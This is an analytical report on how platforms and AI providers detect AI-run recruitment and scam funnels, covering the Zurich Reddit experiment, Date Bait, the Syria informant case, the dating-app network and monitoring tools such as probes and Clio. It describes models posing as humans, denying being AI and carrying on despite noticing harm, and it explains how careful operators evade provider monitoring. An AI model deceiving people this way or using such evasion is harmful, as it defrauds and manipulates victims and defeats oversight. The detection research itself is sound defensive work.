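Looking for accounts that work together narrows the search. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) treats detecting coordination as a separate level, above the single post and the single account, and lists simultaneous bursts of activity as one of the signs. It recommends testing detectors on "active-benign" users, who post as often as bots but don't coordinate with anybody. They would be a harder and fairer test than celebrities. But some innocent accounts do coordinate. Ng and Carley describe how the regional accounts of 7News, an Australian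 broadcaster, repost the main account's stories in sync.

### Four months of AI accounts on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly used AI accounts to comment on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed 1,532 of these comments, written by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The AI claimed an identity or experience of its own in 43% of them. The moderators found accounts posing as a rape victim and a trauma counsellor.

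*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) reports that 9% to 18% of its AI comments earned a delta, depending on the version, compared with 3% of human comments. It also reports that users "never raised concerns" that AI might have written the comments.

*Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025) reports that the researchers started with 34 accounts and that Reddit shadow-banned 21 of them within two weeks, hiding their posts from other users. The other 13 stayed active for months. Reddit later said that it had detected "many of these fake accounts", according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*.

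The researchers disclosed the experiment themselves, writing to the moderators on 17 March 2025, after it had ended. The moderators told the forum on 26 April. Reddit's chief legal officer said that neither the moderators nor the company had known about it beforehand, 404 Media reported. So Reddit's filters stopped 21 of the 34 accounts (62%) but apparently didn't lead anyone to the other 13, although the same operator ran them all. Reddit doesn't seem to have explained how it identified the 21, and nobody outside the company knows how many legitimate new users the same filters blocked.

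The comments in this case were public, and half of them were longer than 226 words, a length at which the best text detectors now work well. Other features made detection harder. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the 13 accounts together posted only about 10 to 15 times a day, or roughly once each, and that the researchers told the moderators they had reviewed every comment by hand. The accounts also replied to people who had asked for an argument, so they didn't need to approach strangers. A ring that contacted 10,000 people at that pace would need more than two years. Limits on how many strangers an account may write to therefore make recruitment slower or more expensive, even when the platform detects nothing.

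Reddit says it removes an average of 100,000 accounts a day for bot-driven spam and other harmful activity (Business Standard, *Reddit may ask you to verify if you are human*). In July 2026 PCWPlus reported that Reddit's new language-model systems were preventing 23 million views of spam a day. Neither figure shows what share of removals were mistakes.

### Where the invitations lead

An invitation to another app is weak evidence by itself, but its destination can be stronger evidence. Friends who move to WhatsApp normally exchange their own numbers, while the first-stage agents in a funnel may all send people to the same few recruiters. A platform that groups invitations by destination could notice 20 accounts with no visible connection recommending the same Telegram contact, even if each account had sent only two invitations.

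In the invented political discussion group from the previous section, recruiters sent only 0.7% of the invitations to another app. Suppose that 80% of recruiters' invitations lead to a contact that at least ten unconnected accounts have also recommended, and that 0.1% of innocent invitations do. Recruiters would then send 85% of the invitations to such contacts. But if 1% of innocent invitations did, because activists often share the address of a group chat, the recruiters' share would fall to 36%. Nobody has published a measurement of either rate.

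Tracking links and promo codes can connect accounts in a similar way. A tracking link contains a tag that shows its owner which message or account brought a visitor, and a promo code does the same when the visitor types it in. Shops use them to pay the people who advertise for them. A ring running many agents might use them to see which agent found each recruit. If several accounts share tags from one series, they probably work for the same organisation, though it may be a lawful business, such as a vitamin seller.

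Unless a user reports the chat, end-to-end encryption hides the invitations, links, codes and opening messages from the platform. The platform can still see how accounts register, which of them share a device or a phone number, and how many strangers they write to. On the app where the recruiter is waiting, many people who don't know each other start chats with the same account. This also happens to legitimate businesses, such as a popular plumber.

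### The WhatsApp takedowns

Meta announced in August 2025 that WhatsApp had banned more than 6.8 million accounts linked to scam centres in the first half of that year. Meta said it had caught accounts before the scam centres could use them. An unused account has no conversations to judge, so the evidence presumably came from registration data and links to accounts WhatsApp already knew about. Meta credited its investigations of scam centres but did not publish the signals it used or the number of people it had banned by mistake.

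Meta and WhatsApp worked with OpenAI against a scam centre in Cambodia, apparently the one behind the "Wrong Number" job scam. People who followed the scammers to Telegram earned imaginary money for liking TikTok videos and eventually had to pay a deposit in cryptocurrency. Meta didn't say which company noticed the scam first. OpenAI could see the scammers' drafts and translations, and WhatsApp could see the accounts that received the replies, so each had evidence the other lacked. The investigation in a July 2026 case began with a lead from WhatsApp.

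Unlike the Zurich accounts, these had to be linked to a known criminal business, and that link justified banning them. Investigators would have much less to work from with a new ring that had no such history.

### Labels and proof of personhood

A platform can also require automated accounts to identify themselves. Reddit announced such a policy on 25 March 2026 under the headline "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)", as PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* (2026) describes. Permitted bots get an "App" label. Reddit may ask an account that looks automated to show that a person is present, and may restrict the account if it fails, according to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*.

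A criminal ring won't label its agents, so the platform still has to detect them, but it no longer has to prove what they are for. An unlabelled first-stage agent breaks the labelling rule as soon as it starts talking, even if it breaks no other rule before the handoff. False alarms also do less harm, because the platform can ask flagged users to unlock their phones instead of banning them. A detector with a 4.5% false positive rate would flag 45,000 of a million human users.

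However, the lightest checks prove very little. Reddit began with tools such as Face ID and passkeys, which are cryptographic keys that a person unlocks on their own device. These show that somebody was present at that moment, but not who or what writes the messages. The Zurich researchers could have passed these checks because they were already reviewing every comment, and workers in a scam compound could pass them under orders.

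Proof-of-personhood schemes try to give each person only one credential. World ID, which Reddit is considering, does this by scanning people with a device called the Orb. A ring with ten employees would then have about ten verified accounts instead of thousands. Because an AI agent can hold many conversations from a single account, the platform would also have to limit how many strangers each verified person could contact, which would affect salespeople too.

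The main objection to face scans is that people use sites like Reddit because nobody there knows who they are. Somebody asking for help with an abusive partner may not want to scan their face first, even with a good privacy policy. Alexis Ohanian, who co-founded Reddit, wrote, "I just don't know how to sell face-scanning to redditors", quoted in Engadget's *Reddit is weighing identity verification methods to combat its bot problem* (2026).

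Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, says the aim is to confirm that a person is behind the account, not to find out who that person is. Most users will never see a check, and CyberInsider's *Reddit to crack down on AI bots while protecting user anonymity* notes that the company is looking for methods that preserve privacy. With suitable cryptography, a site can confirm that a visitor holds a valid credential without learning their name or recognising them on other sites. Some countries complicate this by requiring government ID for age checks, though Slashdot reports that Reddit prefers other methods.

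Passkeys needn't reveal anything about their owner, but one person can create many of them, so they don't limit how many accounts a ring can run. A scheme that enforces one credential per person has to detect when someone comes back for a second, so it must keep a record derived from their body or documents. Cryptography can make that record harder to misuse, but users still have to trust whoever collects it.

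## Operations that AI companies found and shut down

A model provider starts from the text that customers send to its models and get back, whereas a platform can look at accounts and networks. OpenAI and Anthropic regularly publish reports on criminal and state-backed operations that they found among their customers and banned. Most of these operations used AI to translate, write propaganda or break into computers, but one comes close to a staged recruitment process with an AI agent handling the first stage.

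### Operation Date Bait

In February 2026 OpenAI described a scam operation, very likely run from Cambodia, that targeted men in Indonesia. OpenAI had banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts and one API customer, whose own software sent requests to OpenAI's models. Some of the users barely hid what they were doing, and at least one asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer".

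The scam began with paid social media ads for a fake dating and escort service called "Klub Romantis". The scammers used ChatGPT to write the text and aimed the ads at men with expensive tastes, using keywords such as "golf", "yachts" and "fine dining". The ads linked to an AI chatbot instructed to pose as a flirtatious receptionist. It asked each man to choose from a menu of types of women and relationships, then sent him to Telegram with a tracking link and a promo code.

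On Telegram, receptionist personas continued the conversation in increasingly romantic and sexual language. People using ChatGPT did some of this work and automated software did the rest. The personas invited the men to join fake dating sites, which showed "available girls" and a feed of AI-written messages congratulating invented clients on their prizes. Once a man trusted the receptionist, a "mentor" took over and pressed him to complete increasingly expensive "missions", such as buying a VIP card, supporting a woman in a competition or paying a hotel deposit. The mentor used ChatGPT to write and translate the messages.

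The scammers called the last and largest payment the "kill" and invented a fee to justify it. One letter demanded 20.5 million rupiah to correct a supposed data-processing error. OpenAI converts this to $12,000, but it was worth roughly $1,200. When a man had paid as much as he could, they blocked him and marked the case as closed.

The scammers running the chats were organized something like a sales office, with a "Lead Generation" department, a "Reception Team" and a "Supervisor Team". They used ChatGPT to translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers, to help track each department's performance, and to produce daily reports. These reports listed each victim's status, the staff assigned to him and his "kill" value, the scammers' estimate of what they could get from him at the end.

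Date Bait has most of the parts of a staged recruitment funnel, including an AI receptionist at the start, a move to another app and a specialist who asks for the money. Screening for receptivity is harder to find. OpenAI describes the receptionist sorting the men by preference, but not turning anybody away. Men who ignored the ad, disliked the menu or didn't follow the link dropped out by themselves. The Nigerian scam emails that Herley studied select people in the same way, with almost no effort from the scammer. The clearest judgment of a target's worth is the "kill" value, which the scammers calculated themselves.

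The ads brought the men to the chatbot, so a limit on how many strangers an account can contact would not have slowed this ring down. The company that sold the ads had the best chance to stop it early.

The receptionist's chats alone could have come from a real escort agency. The daily reports, which came from the scammers' use of ChatGPT as an office assistant, ruled that out. If the ring had not used ChatGPT for its paperwork, OpenAI would have had much less evidence of the chatbot's purpose.

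The number of victims is uncertain. OpenAI first says that the operation was likely defrauding hundreds of people a month. When it discusses impact, it says only that the scammers' own inputs suggest they may have been talking to hundreds of targets at a time and making thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI could not verify either claim. Many of the men they talked to may never have paid anything.

### Recruiting informants in Syria

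Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes the closest case from intelligence work. An operator aligned with the Chinese government used Claude to look for informants in Syria. The operator offered to pay for reports on Uyghur fighters who had recently joined the new Syrian army, in units that China designates as terrorist.

Well before sending the first message, the operator used their own software to copy conversations in bulk from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels. The operator may have had accounts in the groups, since end-to-end encryption doesn't protect a group from its own members. Claude turned this material into structured profiles in Chinese, noting who was short of money, separated from family or disillusioned with the cause. The operator singled out people with relatives still in Xinjiang, the Uyghurs' home region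 in China. Anthropic points out that only somebody working with China's domestic security services could use those relatives as leverage.

Claude then scored the candidates for approachability and drafted recruitment scripts in Syrian Arabic, which the operator didn't speak. During the conversations, it translated replies and advised the operator on what to do next. It also played an Arabic-speaking "expert" who checked the messages for dialect, military vocabulary and psychology. It then formatted the results for the operator's superiors. Anthropic suspects that a case officer was to take over from there.

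The model chose the people and coached the operator, while a human held the conversations. With a first-stage agent, these roles are partly reversed. Most of the screening happened before contact, based on what people had written in groups, much as Mantello and colleagues imagined for their extremist "friending bot". A platform looking for accounts that write to hundreds of strangers and drop most of them would probably have missed this operation, because an operator with a good shortlist only needs to write to a few people. Anthropic was better placed to notice it because the operator was asking its model to score people.

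Claude declined several requests, including some for covert interrogation and large numbers of fake personas. But it did the profiling, scoring and scriptwriting, which a recruiter needs most. The case is rare evidence of how a model responds when asked to screen recruits. Anthropic doesn't publish the prompts, so outsiders can't tell how openly the operator explained the purpose.

Anthropic assesses with low confidence that the operator was a contractor for Chinese state security rather than part of it. Anthropic doesn't report how many people the operator approached, how many replied or whether anyone agreed to inform.

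The case that OpenAI calls "Silver Lining Playbook" shows that an intelligence approach can begin with an ordinary-looking job offer. A few ChatGPT accounts, probably in China, drafted emails to state-level US officials and to policy analysts, offering paid consulting work for a supposed Hong Kong firm named Nimbus Hub Consulting. The drafts praised the recipient's public-sector experience and promised bonuses, but were vague about the work. They always proposed moving to a video call on WhatsApp, Zoom or Teams.

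OpenAI acknowledges that some of these requests resembled plausible recruitment invitations. It was suspicious because of the combination of details. The users wrote in the simplified characters used in mainland China rather than the traditional ones usual in Hong Kong, and one of them asked for help installing software that swaps faces during live video. Even so, OpenAI claims only a "possible intention" to recruit. It couldn't tell whether anybody had sent the emails, and it found no sign that a recipient had replied.

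OpenAI tells recipients that genuine recruiters usually screen people more slowly and name a verifiable job, employer and salary. This is sensible advice for an official who gets such an email. But a detector that used it as a rule would raise false alarms, because a small, honest consultancy may also contact people before it has a job description and may prefer to discuss pay on a call.

### Dating apps with three machines to every person

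The largest operation in this group was a network of more than 20 dating apps, which a Chinese studio built with Claude's help and promoted as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 AI personas, which talked to at least 25,000 people. Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages in that time, which is almost 170,000 a day and an average of up to 94 per person.

About a quarter of the profiles belonged to real people, whom the studio paid per message, video call and social media follow. They could do things Claude couldn't, such as appear on a live call when a suspicious customer wanted to see a face. A smaller model from another company suggested three replies at a time to these workers, who only had to tap one. The customers, who were in the United States, paid with in-app coins when they ran out of free messages and matches.

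The studio earned money from the conversation itself and had no reason to drop anyone who kept paying, so this was not a recruitment funnel. But it shared some features with one. The personas led each customer through a fixed sequence of conversational stages, and the software tracked who had begun to suspect a bot. A recruiting ring could use such a record to decide whom to drop. The workers' video calls also show that a human can step in for a few minutes to restore trust, then hand a mostly automated account back to the software.

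The most important finding for detection is that the system prompt, according to Anthropic, read like an ordinary role-play or companion app, even though it told the personas never to disclose that they were automated and to deflect requests for photos or video calls. Anthropic also says that neither the deception nor the way the studio made money was visible in any single exchange. Role-play apps often tell a model to stay in character, but their customers know that they are talking to a machine. This studio deceived its customers in its advertising, which the model never saw.

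The model stayed in character in practically every exchange Anthropic sampled. In a few, its private reasoning noted the harm but it carried on, for example when a customer mentioned a serious illness or was in acute distress.

Anthropic doesn't say how it discovered the network. It does say that most of the accounts reached Claude through Chinese resellers, and that its general checks for account abuse often shut such accounts down. How the studio bought access may therefore have exposed it more than what its personas wrote. A ring that registered a company in a permitted country and paid its bills would not have been exposed in that way.

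### Other bots for scammers and political clients

In the earlier cases, AI handled less of the funnel. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a Telegram bot that sold help with romance scams and had more than 10,000 monthly users. It gave access to several companies' models and advertised Claude as the one with "high EQ", or emotional intelligence. In one example, a user asked the bot to compliment a potential victim. The users were presumably scammers, so the number of people they targeted could have been much larger.

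With a bot like this, the model provider's customer is the bot's owner, whose requests come from thousands of users targeting different people. That would make it difficult to follow one target through a funnel, though the bot's public advertising left little doubt about its purpose.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) covers an "influence-as-a-service" business that ran more than 100 fake accounts on X and Facebook for political clients. Claude wrote posts and decided whether each account should like, share, comment on or ignore other people's posts. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real users. This partly resembles screening, because a model decided who got attention, but it judged how well a post fitted a client's politics, not how receptive its writer was. Anthropic describes no attempt to pass anyone to a human.

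Anthropic linked a more recent political network to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an opposition group in exile. The operators had Claude study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, told it that it was now this man, and used it to hold live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts didn't realise they weren't talking to him. The network also analysed about 52,000 archived messages from these conversations to build psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran.

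In this case AI both talked to people and assessed them, as a first-stage agent would. However, the contacts thought they were talking to somebody they knew, so the AI didn't have to win over strangers. Anthropic doesn't mention a recruiter waiting for the most promising contacts, though the profiles would have been useful to one.

### How the companies found them

The table compares these operations with a Cambodian scam network described in OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026). The network operated in or around the border city of Poipet and ran romance, investment and gambling scams. Some of its members also posed as police collecting fines.

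| Operation | Where AI came in | What the company saw | What led to discovery | Time before the ban | What remains unverified or unreported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date Bait | Ads, first contact, sorting, trust-building, demands for money | Drafts, translations, daily reports on victims | Not given | Not given | Number of victims, income |
| Informants in Syria | Profiling, scoring, scripts, live advice | Copied group chats, profiles, scripts, replies | Not given | Not given | Operator's employer, results |
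| Silver Lining Playbook | Drafts of first emails | Drafts, research questions, a target's LinkedIn profile | Not given | Not given | Whether anyone sent the emails |
| Dating apps | App code, conversations | Personas' messages, system prompt, developer documents | Not given | Not given; two weeks of activity described | Customers' losses |
| Romance bot on Telegram | Replies for scammers to send | The bot's advertising and examples of its use | Independent researcher | No ban mentioned | Number of targets, losses |
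| Influence-as-a-service | Posts, decisions on whom to engage | Personas, decisions, posts | Anthropic's own analysis tools and classifiers | Not given | Whether a state was behind it |
| Impersonated Iranian activist | Live conversations, profiling, propaganda | Instructions, stored memory files, messages | Anthropic's internal investigation | Not given | Degree of central control |
| Poipet network, July 2026 | First contact, trust-building, demands for money | Translations, forged documents, staff records | Lead from WhatsApp | Not given | Number of targets, losses |

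Two of the four discoveries that the companies explain began with outsiders. Companies also give each other tips, which can lead them to suspect a customer who had seemed unremarkable. A lead from Meta started OpenAI's investigation of a Russian propaganda operation in Africa, and a tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to an account that mass-produced political posts in Kenya.

Luck can also help an investigation. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes how a Cambodian ring sent one of its mass text messages to an OpenAI investigator. The text invited people to join a WhatsApp group about investing, where half a dozen accounts were having a lively discussion. One posed as an expert and the others as investors with varying degrees of confidence. A newcomer would have thought six people were talking, but OpenAI could see that the scammers had translated the whole discussion from Chinese in a single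 block. The investigator had both the target's view and the provider's, which is rare.

In many cases the clearest evidence is the paperwork. Members of the Poipet network used ChatGPT to record workers' debts and fines, and some conversations mentioned detention and escape. A scam centre in Myanmar used ChatGPT to allocate desks and dormitory places. In October 2026 OpenAI reported on two propaganda operations. The Russian operators appeared to use ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

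A Russian influence operation set up a fake research centre and hired people in Latin America to work for it. OpenAI believes these employees did their research in good faith, without knowing who was behind the centre (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). They were therefore unlikely to complain, so a platform that relied on user reports would probably have missed this recruitment.

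A careful ring can avoid leaving such evidence by using one model for the conversations and another, perhaps on its own computers, for everything else. The dating-app studio already split its work among several companies' models, so no single provider handled all of it. Anthropic shared its findings with the other companies only after it had found the operation.

### What the reports leave out

The companies do not say how long any of the eight operations had been running before they stopped it. Two hacking cases in Anthropic's August 2025 report show how widely that time can vary. Anthropic automatically banned two of four accounts that a North Korean group had just created, and the group abandoned the other two without sending any prompts. A Chinese hacker used Claude over a nine-month campaign against targets in Vietnam. Delay matters for an automated funnel because, at the dating apps'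 rate, one extra month would mean about five million more messages.

A ban may also not last. OpenAI says large scam centres very often try to start again with a few changes. In one of Anthropic's cases, which involved biology research rather than fraud, the operator returned within days.

The reports also omit how many people reached each stage. For Date Bait, the missing figures include how many men clicked on the ads, how many the receptionist sent to Telegram and how many paid. OpenAI may not have these figures, since much of this happened outside its models, but the daily reports on victims presumably contained some of them. Even rough figures would show how much the AI stage reduced the number of men.

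The most serious omission from these reports is how many innocent customers were investigated or banned. In Anthropic's Kenyan case, an account produced batches of exactly 50 posts that looked like spontaneous comments, most of them praising a minister or attacking the opposition. The same person used an identical workflow to promote shops. Anthropic has since built detectors around the operation's "behavioral signature", which may be common among marketing agencies. Disguised advertising isn't admirable, but it differs from a covert political campaign, and Anthropic doesn't report how often its detectors confuse the two.

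Companies have good reasons for some of this secrecy. If a company explained exactly what gave a ring away, the next ring would avoid it. That is a weaker reason to withhold totals, such as the number of accounts banned for fraud and the share later restored, because scammers can't do much with them.

### Why the cases give no detection rate

An operation appears in these reports only if it used the reporting company's models, the company noticed it, investigators worked out what it was, and somebody chose to publish it. The reports are therefore not a representative sample of how criminals use AI agents. They also omit the operations that the company missed, so readers can't use them to calculate its recall, the share of operations it detects.

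The companies are fairly open about how they choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says that its September 2026 cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it has found. In its spring 2025 report, Anthropic said that the cases were representative of broader patterns, but that it had selected them because they clearly illustrated new trends. It also described its investigators as a safety net for harms that routine detection misses. The reports therefore probably include few operations that an automatic filter stopped on the first day, and they can't include any that nobody noticed.

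The example below uses invented numbers to show how little one can infer about unpublished cases from the published ones. It calls a ring careless if it uses the same model for its paperwork and its conversations, and careful otherwise. The provider finds and publishes the same 12 cases in both scenarios.

| | Scenario A: rings | Scenario A: found | Scenario B: rings | Scenario B: found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
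| Careless | 20 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Careful | 80 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Total | 100 | 12 (12%) | 28 | 12 (43%) |

Ten of the 12 published rings are careless in both scenarios, so a reader of the 12 reports can't tell which scenario is true. In scenario A, four fifths of all rings are careful and nearly all of those are still operating, yet the reports make it look as if rings usually give themselves away.

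OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others use it to commit them. This figure has the same problem, because people who ask whether a message is a scam state their purpose, while scammers have reason to hide theirs. If the estimate counts only the scam use that OpenAI can recognise, and OpenAI recognises half of it, the true ratio is at most 1.5 to 1. OpenAI doesn't explain how it arrived at the figure.

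Companies could estimate the total number of rings the way ecologists estimate animal populations, by taking two samples and counting how many animals turn up in both. Suppose that 60 rings exist, a model provider finds 20 of them, a messaging company independently finds 30, and 10 are on both lists. Multiplying 20 by 30 and dividing by 10 gives the correct total of 60. The method fails when the companies help each other. If the messaging company tells the provider about five rings it had missed, the provider's list grows to 25 and the overlap to 15. The estimated total then falls to 50, and both companies appear to catch a larger share than they do. To avoid this, they would have to record which rings each had found before any tip arrived. The estimate would still be too low if some rings were hard for both companies to detect, such as those with few messages and no paperwork.

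A provider can measure recall more directly by having testers secretly run harmless imitations of these funnels and counting how many its staff catch. The provider would know the total number of imitations, but the result would only apply to rings that behave like the testers. None of the case reports includes such a test.

A single well-documented case shows that something is possible, but not how common it is. A company may publish more cases than it did last year because it has more criminals among its customers, better investigators or more people writing reports.

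## What a model provider can see in a deployment

Paperwork and tips exposed several of the operations in the previous section, but a provider can't count on either. Without them, it has to examine the deployment itself, meaning one agent with its system prompt, tools, conversations and the account that pays for it. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes what the provider can and can't see. The provider receives everything the deployer sends to the model, returns the model's answers and can tie both to an account. It doesn't see what the agent does with the answers, or the deployer's own software, which may rewrite messages before they reach the model.

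### Signals and the lawful deployments that share them

The table lists signs that might reveal a first-stage agent. A tool call is a request from the model to the deployer's software, for example to look up a contact or send a message. The provider sees the request and any result the software returns to the model.

| Where | Signal | Lawful deployment that looks the same | What could separate them |
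|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | A human persona, with orders to deny being an AI | Role-play or companion app | Whether customers know they are talking to a machine |
| System prompt | Scoring people for loneliness, debt or grievances | Charity for isolated people, debt adviser | Whether people with high scores get help or a request |
| System prompt | A rule for when to hand over to a human | Sales or customer support | Whether the human works for a named organisation |
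| Tool calls | Searches in a contact database | Customer records of any business | Where the contacts came from and whether they agreed to hear from it |
| Tool calls | Messages sent through bots | Customer service on a messaging app | One official business account or many that look personal |
| Tool calls | Tracking links for each chat | Advertising agency | Where the links lead |
| Traffic | One prompt used with hundreds of strangers, most of them soon dropped | Job recruiter, sales team | Who wrote first, and who stopped replying |
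| Account | Payment in an unrelated name | Freelancer paid through a client | Business records |
| Account | A hidden or changing location | Traveller, or anyone who uses a VPN for privacy | Little, without other evidence |
| Account | Several accounts that share a card or connection | Agency with one account per client | Whether the accounts run the same prompt for the same purpose |

Most of the evidence in the last column is outside the provider's logs, as the dating-app studio's false advertising was.

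The traffic is more useful, because the provider can usually tell who wrote first. Like a recruiter's agent, a crisis line's chatbot may have a persona, score people's vulnerability and pass the worst cases to a human counsellor. But people in distress contact the crisis line, whereas most recruiters have to approach strangers. Checking who wrote first isn't reliable either, since the men in Operation Date Bait came to the chatbot through ads.

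The provider can also check what the score measures. Sales software rates people too, but normally on budget and interest. The operator in the Syria case looked for debts, family separation and disillusionment, and a prompt that tells the model to look for these has far fewer innocent explanations. However, a deployer can calculate the score in its own software and ask the model only for friendly replies, so an ordinary system prompt doesn't show that a deployment is harmless.

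### Classifiers and probes

Much of the automatic monitoring checks one exchange at a time. A classifier is a separate model that reads the main model's input, its output, or both, and scores the text for harm. A probe is a much smaller program that researchers train to recognise patterns in the main model's internal activity, the long lists of numbers the model computes while it processes text. Because the main model computes these numbers anyway, running a probe takes very little extra computation.

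Google uses probes on its Gemini models to catch people seeking help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) compared one of these probes with a full language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, instructed to do the same job. Both judged only the text going into the monitored model.

| | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts wrongly flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
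| Lawful security questions wrongly flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Lawful longer conversations about security wrongly flagged | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Short attack requests missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |

The probe wrongly flagged lawful security questions about ten times as often as ordinary prompts, and lawful conversations about security 16 times as often. The percentages for these conversations fit a test set of only 61, so the 11.5% wrongly flagged is probably 7 conversations. The true rate could plausibly be from 6% to 22%.

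These false alarms partly reflect how Kramár and colleagues chose the cut-off. They counted a wrong flag on an ordinary prompt as 25 times as bad as one on a lawful security question. This is sensible for a company with a huge number of ordinary users, but it gives security professionals a disproportionate share of the false alarms. If a recruiting detector were tuned in the same way, its false alarms would fall mostly on lawful dating and sales bots.

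Chemists had a similar problem with earlier classifiers that Anthropic developed to stop people from getting help with chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that they blocked an additional 3.4% of chemistry-related queries, beyond those the model itself refused.

Combining the two methods can reduce both errors and cost. In one arrangement, the probe classifies the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to a language model. Kramár and colleagues found that this cost about a fiftieth as much as using Gemini 2.5 Flash alone and made fewer errors, weighted by seriousness, though the margins of error were wide. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) found that the errors of a probe and a separate classifier are more independent of each other than those of two separate classifiers.

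None of these error rates is for detecting recruiting, and no provider appears to have published one that is. The closest evidence comes from romance scams, where the commercial filters that Gressel and colleagues tested did not flag any dialogue for the right reason. Recruiting would also be harder for a probe to detect than a cyberattack, because someone who wants an attack eventually has to ask for one.

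### Summarising many conversations

Some signals appear only when the provider looks at many conversations together. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the tool Anthropic built for this purpose. Anthropic now calls the tool Anthropic Insights (Anthropic, 2026).

A small model summarises each conversation. Software then groups similar summaries, and a larger model gives each group a title and a short description. Staff look through the groups for anything suspicious. The team estimated the cost at $48.81 for 100,000 conversations, or about a twentieth of a cent each. That is a hundredth of the five cents assumed earlier for a screening chat, so cost is not a major obstacle to this kind of monitoring.

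| Test of Clio | Result |
|---|---|
| Staff compared 200 real conversations with their summaries | 96% of summaries accurate |
| Staff checked the titles of groups | 99% accurate for random conversations, 96% for ones that safety tools had flagged |
| Staff checked which group each conversation was in | About 3% in the wrong group |
| Clio sorted 19,476 invented ordinary chats into 20 topics | 94% correct |
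| Clio sorted 19,488 invented harmful chats into 18 topics | 84% correct |
| Staff and a model rated how concerning the 200 real conversations were | Correlation of 0.84 |

Tamkin and colleagues say the drop to 84% came partly from Claude's reluctance to write harmful examples, which made the test data worse, and from overlap between the harmful topics.

Most of these figures measure whether Clio describes conversations correctly, not how often it finds criminals or puts innocent customers under suspicion. An accurate summary of a screening chat might read "the user discusses work and hobbies with a new friend", which would give staff no reason to look further. The tests also used consumer chats or invented ones, whereas the deployer of a first-stage agent would probably be an API customer. Anthropic runs Clio on part of its API traffic for safety investigations but hasn't published the results.

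Clio has nevertheless found coordinated abuse that no single conversation would have revealed. In one case, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but an investigation showed that the accounts were working together, and Anthropic banned them. In another, many accounts used the same elaborate prompt for sexual role-play. A ring that ran one screening prompt from many accounts would leave a similar pattern.

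The system also helped Anthropic find mistakes in its ordinary safety classifiers. They often wrongly flagged people asking for help with CVs and job applications, perhaps because these contain so many personal details. A detector for recruiters could easily have the same problem. The classifiers also missed conversations, flagging only 31% of those in a group that Clio had labelled as unconstrained role-play with sensitive themes.

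Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio can't determine what a user intends and is not useful for finding rare behaviour, since it looks for patterns across many conversations. Anthropic therefore doesn't automatically ban anyone based on a Clio group. In its 2026 account, Anthropic adds that results depend on how researchers word their questions, and that errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the underlying chats. Safety staff are better placed to catch errors, because a few of them may read conversations that Anthropic's systems have flagged.

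Clio analyses usage across customers, while hierarchical summarisation usually examines one customer in depth. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues developed the method at Anthropic for a version of Claude that can operate a computer (*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*). A model summarises each interaction in a few hundred tokens. It then reads hundreds of these summaries together and writes a report on what the customer is doing, with a harm rating and references to typical examples. A reviewer who finds the report worrying can check the examples.

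Staff judged 96% of the individual summaries accurate enough to assess harm and 98% complete enough to do so. Sumers and colleagues also measured precision and recall for the harm ratings of whole customers, but they did not publish those figures, which would be the most useful ones here.

In their example, one interaction isn't enough because a request to click a button on a website could come from a developer testing a page or from a click farm, which cheats advertisers with fake clicks. For a recruiting agent, the report might show that most chats ended after a few friendly turns and that the rest led to the same Telegram contact. That pattern points to a staged recruitment funnel much more clearly than any single chat does, but it would also fit a recruitment agency that interviews people on Telegram.

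In a study of cyber misuse, Anthropic also gave each actor a risk score from 0 to 100 that combined three signals, including the actor's threat profile and how much the model contributed to the requested harm. The score can help investigators prioritize cases, but it isn't an error rate.

### Why 500 chats can be better than one

A provider can turn a weak detector into a strong one by adding up its results across the chats in a deployment. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a detector flags 10% of recruiting chats and 1% of innocent ones. The provider has 100 recruiting deployments and 100,000 innocent ones, each with 500 chats.

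The detector is nearly useless on a single chat because it misses nine out of ten recruiting chats, and about 99% of the chats it flags are innocent. Over 500 chats, though, it should flag about 50 in a recruiting deployment and 5 in an innocent one. If every chat had the same independent chance of a wrong flag, nearly every recruiting deployment would reach 20 flags, but fewer than one innocent deployment in a million would. A provider could then find almost all the recruiters, and hardly anyone else, by investigating every deployment with at least 20 flags.

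The weak point is the assumption that errors are independent. All 500 chats in a deployment share a system prompt, a persona and a purpose. If a lawful dating bot's flirtatious questions trigger the detector in one chat, they will probably trigger it in many others. An average error rate of 1% can therefore include a few innocent deployments with much higher rates, as in this version of the example.

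| | Recruiting | Ordinary innocent | Lawful dating and sales bots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployments | 100 | 99,000 | 1,000 |
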